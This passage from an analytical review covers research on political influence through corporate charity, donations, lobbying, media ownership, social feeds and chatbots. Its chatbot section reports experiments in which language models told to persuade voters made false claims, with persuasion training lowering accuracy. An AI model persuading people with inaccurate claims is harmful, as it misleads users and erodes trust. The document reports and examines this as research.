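Companies can also please politicians by donating to charities. In 2010, while Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over credit card fees, its foundation gave $6,000 to a charity named after Joe Baca, a California congressman on the House Financial Services Committee. A single gift like this is not proof of lobbying, so *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) looked for a pattern in grants from 324 foundations of large American companies between 1998 and 2014.

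One study found that a company's foundation gave more to charities in a representative's district when the representative's committees covered more of the issues on which the company was lobbying. Contributions from the company's political action committee (PAC), which collects money and gives it to candidates, followed the same pattern. When a representative left Congress, grants to the district fell and later recovered. The study tracked each foundation's giving to the same district over time, so a company's lasting attachment to its home town cannot explain the result.

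To estimate how much corporate charity is political, the study assumes that all PAC money is political and that political charity responds to committee seats just as strongly as PAC money does. A 10% rise in the number of shared issues went with about 6.4% more PAC money but only 0.4% more charity. The ratio of the two effects gives the political share:

political share of charity = 0.040 / 0.637 ≈ 6.3%

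If 6.3% of the $18 billion that companies gave to charity in 2014 was political, the total was $1.13 billion, about two and a half times what PACs gave to candidates and about a third of federal lobbying spending. This estimate assumes that committee seats raise the value of PAC money and charity equally. If they raise the value of PAC money twice as much, the political share doubles to 12.6%. The study did not measure what companies received in return.

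*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) came closer to measuring this by matching corporate grants to non-profits with public comments on proposed federal rules from 2003–2016. American agencies must publish proposed rules and consider the public's comments before making them final. A regulator might reasonably give more weight to a company's argument if an independent charity makes it too. A non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it money in the previous year. Its comments were also closer in content to the company's than other non-profits' comments were, and closer than its own were when it had not just received a grant.

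When a company's recent grantee commented on the same rule as the company, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's language and more likely to cite the company. The company seems to have received more attention, but the agency did not necessarily change the rule in its favour.

Non-profits may have changed their views for money, or companies may have found and funded groups that already agreed with them. The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists. The association went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the scientific evidence "unclear". That looks like a change of view, but the timing could be a coincidence. Even if nobody changed their mind, a regulator who did not know about the grants would overestimate how many independent groups supported the company.

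*Hall of Mirrors* bears more directly on the common-cause claim than the other studies do, because the information capture it describes could affect the public as well as regulators. Members of the public may trust the same dentists or charities that regulators do, so a single grant could both weaken a rule and mislead the public. However, the study measured only the effect on regulators.

### Do donors profit when their candidate wins?

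If donations buy valuable favours, a company should be worth more when a politician it funded takes office. Researchers can test this using very close elections. Luck largely decides whether a candidate gets 50.1% or 49.9% of the vote, so companies that backed narrow winners should otherwise resemble companies that backed narrow losers.

Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch used this approach in *Quid Pro Quo?* and found that, on average, companies did not systematically benefit when a candidate they had funded won. The Public Affairs Council, a trade association that welcomes the result, reports in *No PAC Money Quid Pro Quo* that their data covered more than 2,800 corporations. It quotes the researchers as saying that any gains are "so small that we are not able to statistically detect them". The result does not rule out small gains, or large ones in a few cases. The researchers accept that some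 cases may be troubling and that there may be other good arguments for campaign finance rules.

The test also compares funded winners with funded losers, so it doesn't measure how policy would differ without donations. A company that gives to both candidates will have funded the winner either way. And if legislators are helpful to anyone who might donate, as the CREDO experiment suggests, they may treat a rival's donors just as well as their own. In either case, money could influence policy a great deal even if it made no difference to the company which candidate won.

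Other studies of close elections disagree with this one. Akey (2012), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, looked at special elections, which are held between regular elections to fill vacant seats. Other political news is less likely to be moving share prices at those times. After close contests, companies that had given to the winner outperformed companies that had given to the loser by 1.7% to 6.8% of their market value.

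This effect seems too large for donations alone to explain. Federal law limits a PAC's gift to a candidate to $5,000 per election. For a company worth $10 billion, the lower estimate is $170 million, or 34,000 times such a gift. If $5,000 bought that much, every large company would give the maximum to every serious candidate. The donation is more likely a sign of a wider relationship, including lobbying and personal contacts, that becomes valuable when the politician wins. Special elections are also rare, so a few unusual cases could affect the estimate.

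In *Political Influence and Government Investment*, Brogaard, Denes and Duchin (2016) studied government contracts, again using donations in close elections, along with the 2009 economic stimulus law. They found that politically influential companies won more and larger contracts, with weaker competition and looser oversight, and successfully renegotiated the terms. This need not contradict *Quid Pro Quo?*, because a $5 million contract would be a substantial favour but far too small to show up in the share price of a company worth billions.

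*Betting on the right horse*, which uses House elections from 1974 to 2024, finds that corporate donations rise in a district after the incumbent dies. The death makes the seat more competitive for reasons unrelated to the donors. The paper's model assumes that companies trade money for favours and that candidates in tight races need the money more. If so, favours should be easiest to buy in close races, which makes the lack of a detectable benefit in *Quid Pro Quo?* more surprising. But companies that only wanted their preferred candidate to win would also give more when the race was close.

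Changes to the rules on donations have also had no apparent effect on the share prices of the companies concerned. *Campaign Finance Regulations* examined share prices around major regulatory decisions that affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving, and concludes that the idea of donations buying very high returns is "almost surely wrong". The result counts against very high returns but is weaker evidence against influence in general, because investors may have expected companies to switch to lobbying or charity, or rivals' donations may have been cancelling each other out.

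### Why is there so little money in politics?

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that companies spend remarkably little on politics considering how much governments could give them. This was still true around 2008, when federal lobbying was a $4 billion industry aimed at policies worth trillions. In a 2003 article, *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere and James Snyder and the economist John de Figueiredo argued that donating is mostly a way of taking part in politics, which people pay for because they enjoy it, and not an investment. They also surveyed earlier research on donations and found that more than three-quarters of it was inconclusive or pointed the other way.

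Kalla and Broockman reply that most of this research could easily have missed an effect. A donor who gives to three legislators may get a friendlier hearing from thirty others who hope to receive money next, so comparing legislators who received money with those who did not would understate its effect. They liken this reasoning to police concluding that guns hardly matter in robberies because robbers seldom fire them.

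Donations may also be the wrong kind of political spending to study. In *Corporate PAC Campaign Contributions in Perspective*, Milyo, Primo and Groseclose (2000) complained that researchers give PAC contributions far too much attention. Federal lobbying cost $3.2 billion in 2014, while PAC contributions for 2013 and 2014 together came to $464 million. Adding lobbying and politically motivated charitable giving makes the total several times larger, but it is still tiny compared with what is at stake.

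Another reply is that spending is low but still profitable. Karam Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied energy legislation in the 2007–2008 Congress. Kang estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law only very slightly, but that the average return on lobbying spending was over 130%.

Lobbying could have effects that are too small for most studies of votes to detect but still worth a lot of money to companies. Suppose a bill is worth $1 billion to a company, and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing from 5% to 5.25%. The expected gain is 0.25% of $1 billion, or $2.5 million, so the company makes a return of 150%, even though the bill will very likely fail. To have a good chance of detecting this difference by counting which bills passed, a researcher would need about 120,000 bills with lobbying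 and another 120,000 without, and Congress would take a very long time to consider that many. Kang's estimate doesn't need so many bills because it relies on a model of how companies decide what to spend, so its accuracy depends on that model.

A high average return raises Tullock's question again, because companies ought to keep spending until another dollar brings in only a dollar. They may already do so, if the first meeting with a senator is worth far more than the tenth. Free riding could also hold spending down where a whole industry would share the benefit. Political favours are also hard to buy in large numbers, because a company can't sue a senator who takes its donation and votes the wrong way. Any exchange therefore depends on trust, which takes years to build. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues see this as one reason clients value a lobbyist who already knows the politician.

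These replies explain why a real effect on policy could be hard to detect, but they do not show that there is one. The evidence that money buys access is much stronger than the evidence that it buys votes. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi 2019), a review, still listed how lobbying affects which policies governments choose among the main unresolved problems.

### Money is not the same as concentrated wealth

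None of these studies compared different distributions of wealth. In the CREDO experiment, both groups of offices heard from the same kind of local donors, who were not necessarily rich. The lobbying studies measured the effect of connections, and the charity studies followed companies rather than their owners.

If influence is as cheap as Kang's estimate suggests, a medium-sized company or a trade association can afford it as easily as a billionaire can, so concentrated wealth may not matter much. Influence would then depend on who has a strong enough reason to lobby, as Stigler argued.

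Access to the most powerful politicians is limited. A senator who spends an hour with one group cannot spend it with another, and only a few lobbyists used to work for the chair of the Finance Committee. When people compete for something in fixed supply, it matters how much richer one bidder is than the rest. A very rich person could outbid everyone else for those lobbyists even if total spending on politics stayed low. To test this, researchers could follow the owners of companies that suddenly become valuable, for instance after going public, and see whether their access to officials grows and other people's shrinks.

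## Experiments and natural experiments on who controls news, feeds and chatbots

Concentrated wealth reduces public knowledge through the news only if rich people end up owning outlets that others would have owned, they change what those outlets report, and audiences know less as a result. The total effect is roughly the product of these three steps, so it is small if any step is small. Researchers have good evidence that owners change the news and mixed evidence that the news affects its audience. Hardly anyone has tested whether rising wealth concentration changes who owns the news.

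### When a station or newspaper has a new owner

In September 2017 Sinclair Broadcast Group, one of the largest owners of American television stations, bought a smaller company with 14 stations. The political scientists Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain used transcripts of local news from 743 stations for the months before and after the purchase. They compared the stations Sinclair bought with rivals in the same cities, which had the same local events to cover and the same potential viewers.

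After Sinclair bought the stations, they gave national politics about three percentage points more of their airtime, a rise of about a quarter. The share for local politics fell by about 1.5 points, from an average of 12.6%. Martin and McCrain also measured slant by checking whether a station's wording was closer to that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. The stations' wording moved to the right by about one standard deviation, which is a typical station's distance from the average.

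Viewers do not seem to have wanted the change, since audiences stayed the same or shrank slightly. But politics was probably not Sinclair's only motive, because its stations also spent more time on scandals involving Donald Trump, which a right-leaning owner had little political reason to publicise. National stories are cheap to make, because one studio can produce a report for every station in the group.

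In *Media Consolidation*, Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi (2026) studied purchases by the three largest television groups during the 2010s to see whether other big owners behave like Sinclair. Sinclair cut mentions of local places by about 10%, Nexstar raised them by a similar amount, and Gray made no significant difference. Sinclair and Nexstar both showed more advertisements. A theory that bigger owners always produce worse news cannot explain why Nexstar's stations became more local. All three groups are publicly traded companies, so the comparison concerns market concentration more than personal wealth.

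An owner with business interests may care less about party politics than about a few stories. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 loosened the limits on how many television stations a company could own. *Corporate ownership and news bias* (Gilens and Hertzman, 2000) compared newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain from the change with newspapers whose parents did not, and found substantial differences in how they reported it. *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands?* (Snider and Page) studied another part of the law, which gave broadcasters free use of airwaves worth between $11 billion and $70 billion. It also concluded that owners' economic interests had affected the news.

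These comparisons are weaker than the Sinclair one, because newspaper companies that own television stations may differ from other newspaper companies in many ways. Snider and Page also warn against generalising from a case where owners had so much at stake. That warning applies less to AI, where a single rule could be worth billions of dollars to an owner.

### Advertising and corruption stories in Hungary

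In Hungary, researchers could watch the same newspapers gain and lose the government's favour. Lajos Simicska, a former roommate of the right-wing prime minister Viktor Orbán, controlled most of the media connected to the right until they fell out in February 2015. *Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2017) tracked where state-owned companies, such as the national lottery, placed their advertisements.

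| Event | What the figures measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbán's party wins the 2010 election | Share of state companies' billboard advertising on Simicska's billboards | 30% | over 80% |
| Simicska's business partner buys the newspaper Metropol in 2011 | Share of their print advertising in Metropol | 20% | 50% |
| Simicska and Orbán fall out in 2015 | Share of their print advertising in the group's two daily newspapers | 60% | 20% |

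Private companies did not make similar changes, so Simicska's outlets had probably not become more or less useful to advertisers. The Metropol increase took only a month, which is too fast for changes in readers' habits to explain. Billboards carry no articles, so the state companies cannot have chosen Simicska's billboards for their journalism.

Simicska's main daily, Magyar Nemzet, also published few articles on government corruption scandals before the quarrel, but afterwards their share rose to about the level in the leading left-wing daily. In 2016 a business group connected to one of Orbán's allies bought Origo, a large news website, and its coverage of corruption fell compared with that of a similar site.

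The quarrel changed Simicska's relationship with the government but not his ownership of Magyar Nemzet, so a change of owner cannot explain what happened there. In the published version of their paper, *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange*, Szeidl and Szucs (2021) estimate that owners' beliefs and the exchange of favours both affected coverage. They add that state advertising can also change who owns the media, because it makes outlets more profitable for investors who support the government.

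This is some of the best evidence of media capture in a country with competitive elections, but it does not fit the common-cause diagram neatly. The money went from the state to friendly owners, so political power was creating private wealth as well as the other way around. A country with less concentrated wealth could have the same problem if its government controlled enough advertising.

Friendly media did not keep Orbán in office indefinitely either. In April 2026, after 16 years in power, his party won 55 of the 199 seats in parliament, against 138 for Péter Magyar's Tisza party, according to Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026). Tisza plans to restore media pluralism, according to the Polish research institute OSW (2026). The defeat shows that the government's media advantage was not overwhelming, but it may still have been large, since nobody knows how earlier elections would have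 gone with a freer press.

### Owners or readers?

*What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) found that US newspapers with the same owner mostly did not sound alike, as they should if owners usually controlled their newspapers' politics. The study covered 433 daily newspapers with about three-quarters of the country's daily circulation, and scored each by how often its news pages used phrases that one party favoured in Congress. In 2005, for example, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times.

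The politics of potential readers explained about 20% of the differences in slant between newspapers. The owner's identity explained about 4%, which could be due to chance. Owners' political donations did not predict slant either. On average, newspapers were close to the slant that Gentzkow and Shapiro calculated would earn the most money.

A measure of party language could miss the bias that Gilens and Hertzman looked for. A newspaper company could publish conservative papers in conservative cities and liberal papers in liberal ones, while playing down stories about its own television licences in both. The data also come from 2005, when sharing articles between newspapers cost more than it does online.

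Matter and Widmer (2026), in *Who Owns the Online Media?*, provide much broader evidence. They traced the owners of 4,578 websites that regularly cover politics, in the United States, Canada and eight European countries. For about 2,000 of these sites they could also compare which events each pair of sites covered, using a score from 0 to 1:

similarity = 2 × events that both sites cover / (events covered by site X + events covered by site Y)

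If one site covers events A, B and C and another covers A and D, they share one event, so their score is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. The average score was 0.42 for pairs of sites with the same immediate owner and 0.04 for other pairs.

Owners may buy sites that are already similar, so Matter and Widmer also looked at pairs of sites that gained or lost a common owner between 2020 and 2023. The same pair scored 0.33 higher when both sites had the same owner. Sites had not been growing more alike before they came under common ownership.

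The 0.33 estimate overstates the effect of a typical purchase because large chains dominate the average. A chain of 100 sites contains 4,950 pairs, while a chain of two contains one. The restructuring of a single group of 102 local American sites accounts for 43% of the pairs whose ownership changed. Without it, the estimate falls to 0.18. When every change of ownership counts equally, however many sites it involved, the estimate is 0.06.

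Co-owned sites may cover the same events only because sharing articles saves money, so Matter and Widmer tested for a political aim by comparing the tone of the reporting. Common ownership made tone more similar for all subjects, but the effect was about twice as large for political events. Much of that gap comes from which events the sites chose to cover. When co-owned sites reported the same event, their tones moved together only slightly more if the event was political (0.156 against 0.131). Owners therefore seem to have some influence on how their sites report politics, but less than the raw comparison suggests.

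Gentzkow and Shapiro's result and this one can both be true, because two sites can cover the same events and still use language that suits their own readers. Matter and Widmer found effects of similar size when they looked only at American sites, so the two studies' results don't differ simply because of differences between America and Europe.

No single owner dominates online news in most of these countries. The usual measure of market concentration is the sum of the squares of all owners' market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly. Based on immediate owners, it was 0.03 in the United States, about the same as for 33 owners with equal shares, and it reached the official threshold for high concentration only in Poland. Owners can therefore strongly affect their own sites while readers still have plenty of other sites.

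Ownership is more concentrated within individual outlets than across the market as a whole, and 71% of outlets have a majority owner. That owner may be a rich person, a foundation, a state body or a company with many shareholders. The study shows that ownership affects content, but not that billionaires own more of the news than they used to.

### From coverage to votes and knowledge

Readers' tastes may come partly from other media. Fox News, a conservative cable channel, started in 1996 and had reached about a fifth of American towns by 2000. Which towns received it had little to do with local politics, once researchers allowed for differences between towns. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that received the channel.

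Later studies used Fox News's channel number as a natural experiment, because people watch a channel more when its number is low, and cable companies assigned Fox's number for reasons largely unrelated to how an area voted. In *Bias in Cable News*, Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu (2017) estimated that watching Fox for an extra two and a half minutes a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 points among people who watched more because of its channel number. Effects of this size matter almost only in close elections.

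*Media Slant is Contagious* (Widmer, Abed Meraim et al., 2020) used the same method to test whether Fox also changed local newspapers. It scored 15.1 million article extracts from 2005–2008 against speeches in Congress. A one-standard-deviation increase in Fox viewing moved local papers half a standard deviation to the right, or about a tenth of the gap between Republican and Democratic speeches.

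Widmer and colleagues think Fox most likely persuaded readers, and the newspapers then followed their readers. The newspapers' coverage shifted several years after Fox arrived, around the time voters were changing, and it shifted more in counties where Fox had changed more votes. The newspapers were probably not just copying Fox, because their reports on local schools and hospitals, which Fox never covered, also shifted.

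The choice between "owners or readers" is therefore slightly misleading. If the owner of one channel changes what people want, and other outlets then supply it, a study of those outlets will wrongly attribute the owner's influence to readers. Gentzkow and Shapiro did check that newspapers were not creating the local politics they appeared to follow. They used data on church attendance from 1972 to 1998, most of which predates Fox News. Readers clearly have tastes of their own, but what they watch also affects those tastes.

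None of this shows that Fox made anyone less informed, since people can change their vote because they learned something true. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who also ran the experiment on donors' access to Congress, came closer to testing knowledge in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025). In September 2020 they recruited 763 regular Fox viewers and offered a randomly chosen group $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, for up to seven hours a week.

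After a month, the viewers paid to switch from Fox to CNN knew more about stories that CNN had covered heavily and Fox had not, including other countries' success in controlling Covid-19. Some of their opinions also changed, and they became more likely to agree that Fox would not report a mistake by Trump. Choosing which stories to leave out therefore affected even loyal partisans. But when the payments stopped, most went back to Fox, and the effects had largely faded about two months later. The experiment also didn't test the effect of switching from CNN to Fox, which might have taught viewers things that CNN had left out.

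Evidence from local television gives less support to the idea that owners reduce public knowledge. Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi found that the big groups' purchases changed coverage but had no significant effect on whether people knew who represented them in the House of Representatives. People do learn this from television, since stations covered the representative more, and viewers knew more, where the broadcast area closely matched a congressional district. The purchases probably had little effect because each usually changed only one of several stations in a city. Consistent with this, the effect on knowledge was larger when the station had a larger share of the local audience.

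Many cities have only one or two newspapers, so a change of owner should matter more there. *Local Journalism under Private Equity Ownership* (Ewens, Gupta and Howell, 2022) studied newspapers bought by private equity firms, which typically aim to raise a company's profits and resell it. After the purchases, the papers employed fewer reporters and editors and published less about local government, and fewer people voted in local elections. But the new owners also increased digital circulation and made the papers less likely to close, so some towns may otherwise have lost their newspaper.

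The effect of ownership on knowledge therefore seems to depend on how many alternatives people have, as Martin and colleagues conclude and models of media capture would predict. If so, the size of an owner's fortune is a poor guide to the damage. A small investment firm that buys a town's only newspaper could do more harm to knowledge there than a billionaire who buys one of its four television stations.

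### Feeds

The owner of a social media platform can influence what people see by changing the program that ranks posts, without employing any journalists. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from 2023, the year after Elon Musk bought X, then called Twitter. The researchers randomly assigned American users to see either the platform's ranked feed or a chronological one.

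After seven weeks, people who had moved from the time-ordered feed to the ranked one had more conservative views on several current issues, including the criminal investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine. Their party loyalty and their dislike of the other side did not change significantly. The ranked feed showed more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news organisations.

Moving people from the ranked feed to the time-ordered one had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch. This could help explain why earlier experiments that switched off ranking on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes, since those users had already spent years with ranked feeds. A legal right to switch off ranking might therefore do little for long-time users.

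The experiment shows what the feed did but not why. A program designed only to keep people on the site could have favoured the same posts if users found them hard to ignore. To measure Musk's own influence, researchers would need results from the same experiment run before he bought the company.

Outsiders can also test feeds that do not yet exist. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, built a browser extension that reordered X posts for 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, some saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and others saw more. Feelings towards the other party changed by about two points on a 100-point scale, warming among those who saw fewer of these posts and cooling among those who saw more. The effect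 is small, but a platform's owner could reorder every user's feed in this way at once, at almost no cost and without telling anyone.

### Chatbots

Chatbots give their owners another kind of control, because one set of instructions can affect millions of private conversations. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to form opinions on unfamiliar political topics and divide a city's budget with help from a chatbot. Each chatbot had a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none. People tended to move towards their chatbot's slant, even when it opposed their own politics.

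*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports larger experiments in which people discussed a coming election with a chatbot told to persuade them to support one of the candidates. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, which is more than political advertisements usually achieve. In Canada and Poland the effects on opposition voters were about 10 points. The chatbots mostly used facts and evidence, though not always accurately, and those arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

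In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the message to the individual mattered less. Models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

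These studies give the most direct experimental reason to expect an owner's control of AI to damage knowledge as well as change opinions. An owner who wanted only to win an argument would have a reason to accept the false claims. But the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, while most chatbot users ask about other things. Users can also ask a rival company's chatbot, and they might trust a company's answers less if they knew it was slanting them. Newer models may be more persuasive or more accurate than the ones tested, so the exact figures will soon be out of date.

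The experiments show what an AI company's owner could achieve by ordering a political slant, but they don't show that any owner has done so. Researchers can search the public record of newspapers and television stations for slant, but nobody outside the company can see most chatbot conversations.

### Takeovers too recent to measure

On October 6, 2026, Paramount Skydance completed its $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one company, now called Skydance (CBS News, *Paramount closes $110 billion deal to acquire Warner Bros. Discovery, creating Skydance*). David Ellison runs it with a co-chief executive. His father, Larry Ellison, co-founded Oracle, which backed the data centre in Saline, Michigan, alongside OpenAI. Twelve state attorneys general had sued to stop the merger but settled in September. California's attorney general said the settlement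 was "not a vote of support", according to Blake (2026), *Paramount Strikes Deal With State AGs*, an article in a newsletter critical of the Trump administration.

Skydance says CNN and CBS News will remain editorially independent (Katz, 2026, *CNN and CBS News Will Stay Separate Under Skydance*). Bari Weiss still runs CBS News and Mark Thompson still runs CNN. But Swann (2026, *I've Wondered If Bari Weiss' CBS News Will Merge With CNN*) found people still speculating about a merger of the two in late November.

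The studies of Sinclair and of news websites suggest that the merged company's two national newsrooms will share more material to save money. The company has roughly $80 billion of net debt and has to cut $6 billion of costs over three years, according to *Paramount Skydance closes $111 billion Warner Bros. Discovery takeover* (2026). Matter and Widmer's estimate for a typical change of ownership, 0.06, is a better guide here than their headline figure of 0.33, which comes mostly from large chains of sites. Even 0.06 may be too high, since the two newsrooms already cover many of the same events.

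Research is less useful for predicting whether either network will move to the right. Sinclair's stations moved right, while the newspapers Gentzkow and Shapiro studied mostly followed their readers' politics, so a forecast depends on whether Skydance behaves more like Sinclair or like those newspapers. Sinclair kept its viewers, but they may have been watching for the weather and sport as much as the politics. People who watch CNN for politics can easily change channel, and the Fox viewers in Broockman and Kalla's experiment went back to Fox once they were no longer paid to watch another channel.

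The Fox studies suggest that if CNN did change and its viewers stayed, the effect on votes would be a fraction of a percentage point and take years to appear. The effect on Americans' general political knowledge would probably be too small for a survey to detect, because they have so many other sources. The merger could still matter, because a shift of half a point can decide a close election. The studies also measured one change at a time, whereas the Ellisons' purchases come on top of changes at other outlets and platforms.

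Given what Gilens and Hertzman found, researchers should look for a larger effect in coverage of the Ellisons' own business interests. Oracle has a great deal at stake in decisions about data centres, so researchers could count how often CBS and CNN report on the centres' electricity use or on local opposition to them, and compare this with coverage at NBC and ABC. The Ellisons took over CBS in 2025 and CNN in 2026, so an effect of ownership should appear at CBS first. If coverage changed at all four networks at the same time, the news itself would be a more likely cause. The count should also include stories about mergers and media regulation, where the company needs the government's goodwill. Hungary's experience suggests that an owner's relationship with the government can matter as much as the owner's opinions, and that coverage can change quickly if that relationship changes.

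Nexstar's $6.2 billion purchase of Tegna, another group of television stations, could have a larger effect on local knowledge. The combined company would own more than 250 stations and reach about 80% of American households with televisions. *Eliminating Ownership Caps Threatens Newsroom Jobs* (Benson, 2026) reported that the chair of the Federal Communications Commission waived a 39% limit to allow this. Nexstar's earlier purchases increased local coverage, so the best available forecast is more local news and more advertisements. But that forecast is based on years when federal rules generally stopped a company from owning two of the four most-watched stations in a city. If Nexstar ends up with two of them in some cities and merges their newsrooms, viewers there will lose an independent source of news, and the earlier results will be a poor guide to the effects.

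## Comparisons across countries and over time

If concentrated wealth weakens both regulation and public knowledge, more unequal places should tend to have weaker regulation and less-informed people, and both should worsen as a place becomes more unequal. Hardly any studies measure all three. Most research on inequality also measures income rather than wealth, because governments tax income and so keep good records of it.

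### Whose opinions policy follows

The best-known evidence that American policy favours the better-off comes from the political scientist Martin Gilens, who collected survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about 1,779 proposed policy changes. He estimated support for each change among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and recorded whether the government made the change within four years. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Benjamin Page included the opinions of middle-income and affluent people and the positions of interest groups in one statistical model. The estimated effect was 0.76 for affluent people's opinions and 0.03 for middle-income people's.

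The "affluent" in this research are not very rich. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, earn together, according to Peter Enns's *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness* (2026). Page and Gilens suspected that multimillionaires and billionaires accounted for much of the influence they had detected, but they cannot test this with their data.

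The affluent and the middle also usually agree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in *When do the Rich Win?* and found that majorities of both groups were on the same side in 1,594 cases, or 89.6%. In the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times (53%) and the middle 87 times (47%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the affluent group's wins were liberal, such as the approval of the abortion pill RU-486.

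These counts may still reflect some affluent influence. Of the policies that only the affluent favoured, 40 of 107 passed (37%), compared with 20 of 78 (26%) that only the middle favoured. The overall score looks more even because most proposals fail, and the middle more often opposed the change. A gap this large between the two pass rates would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so it is suggestive at best.

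In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns made the related suggestion that middle-income Americans do not revolt against their lack of influence because policy usually matches what they want anyway. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015) that people can get the policies they want without having any influence over them. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Bashir objected that the test in the 2014 article tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people by a wide margin. Gilens and Page replied that Bashir's simulated data did not match their real data.

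Enns's 2026 article concerns another of Gilens's methods. To tell the groups apart, Gilens had looked only at the policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. This seems sensible, but it can make a group look powerless when it isn't. Consider four imaginary policies:

| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
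| A | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 40% |

The affluent support A and B more than the poor do, and the poor support C and D more than the affluent do. Within each pair, the policy with 20 points more support among the poor is 10 points more likely to pass. Across all four, the chance of passing does not vary with support among the poor. It averages 40% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of them support a policy. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The chance still rises with affluent support, from 30% to 40% to 50%.

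Enns simulated 1,000 datasets in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence, then applied Gilens's method to them. The typical estimate of influence was −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 that Gilens found in the real data. When Enns accounted for the difference between the two kinds of policy, the real estimates became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

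This does not prove that the two groups have equal influence. The chance of passing rises with affluent support across all four policies in the table, so they would look the same if lawmakers ignored the poor completely. Enns accepts that opinions in the two groups are too similar for these data to show whether their influence is equal.

Enns also found that a policy was more likely to pass if the affluent liked it more than the poor did. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?*, thought this was close to how most people had understood Gilens. Enns doubts that this pattern gives the affluent an advantage, because it also applies to policies that most of them opposed. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the health programme for older people. A higher chance of that cut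 passing would have pleased few people in either group, although it might have pleased people richer than the affluent group.

Treating the public as a whole avoids having to separate income groups. Using Gilens's records of where 43 interest groups stood, Enns estimated an effect of 3.11 for public opinion and 2.37 for business groups, a difference that could be due to chance. Business therefore seems to matter even after accounting for public opinion, though this is evidence about organisations, not their owners. Pollsters also mostly ask about proposals already under discussion, so if rich people can keep a proposal from being made, the data will not include it.

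Researchers have repeated Gilens's approach in Europe, including Schakel (2021) in the Netherlands and Mathisen (2022) in Norway, and have also found that policy follows affluent people's opinions more closely than poorer people's. Incomes in both countries are much more equal than in the United States, so if the results are right, fairly equal incomes do not give poorer people an equal say. If Enns is right, the results are mistaken in the same way as Gilens's. Either way, they give little support to the idea that high income inequality makes governments respond unequally.

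### Press freedom, corruption and democracy

Comparisons between countries are a more direct test. Petrova checked her model of media capture against data from up to 102 countries between 1994 and 2003, with 323 observations of income inequality in all. She measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which here runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has all of it. The organisation Freedom House supplied ratings of press freedom, also out of 100. In Petrova's simplest model of countries over time,

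change in press freedom for each extra Gini point = 0.212 − 0.089 × democracy score

The democracy score runs from 0 to 10. In a full democracy, the formula gives 0.212 − 0.89, or about −0.68, so a country whose Gini coefficient was 10 points higher would have a press freedom rating nearly 7 points lower. In a complete autocracy, the estimate is slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Petrova's theory predicts this pattern.

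The size of the effect is uncertain. Among the 30 or so most democratic countries, Petrova found that 10 extra Gini points went with a press freedom rating only 2.5 to 3.7 points lower. She also compared each country with itself over time, which rules out lasting differences in culture or history as explanations. This gave an estimate nearly as large as her first estimate, but it was significant only at the weak 10% level. Half the countries had no more than two observations of inequality, so there was little change to study. The press freedom ratings also correlate at 0.88 with the democracy scores, which suggests that they partly measure the same thing.

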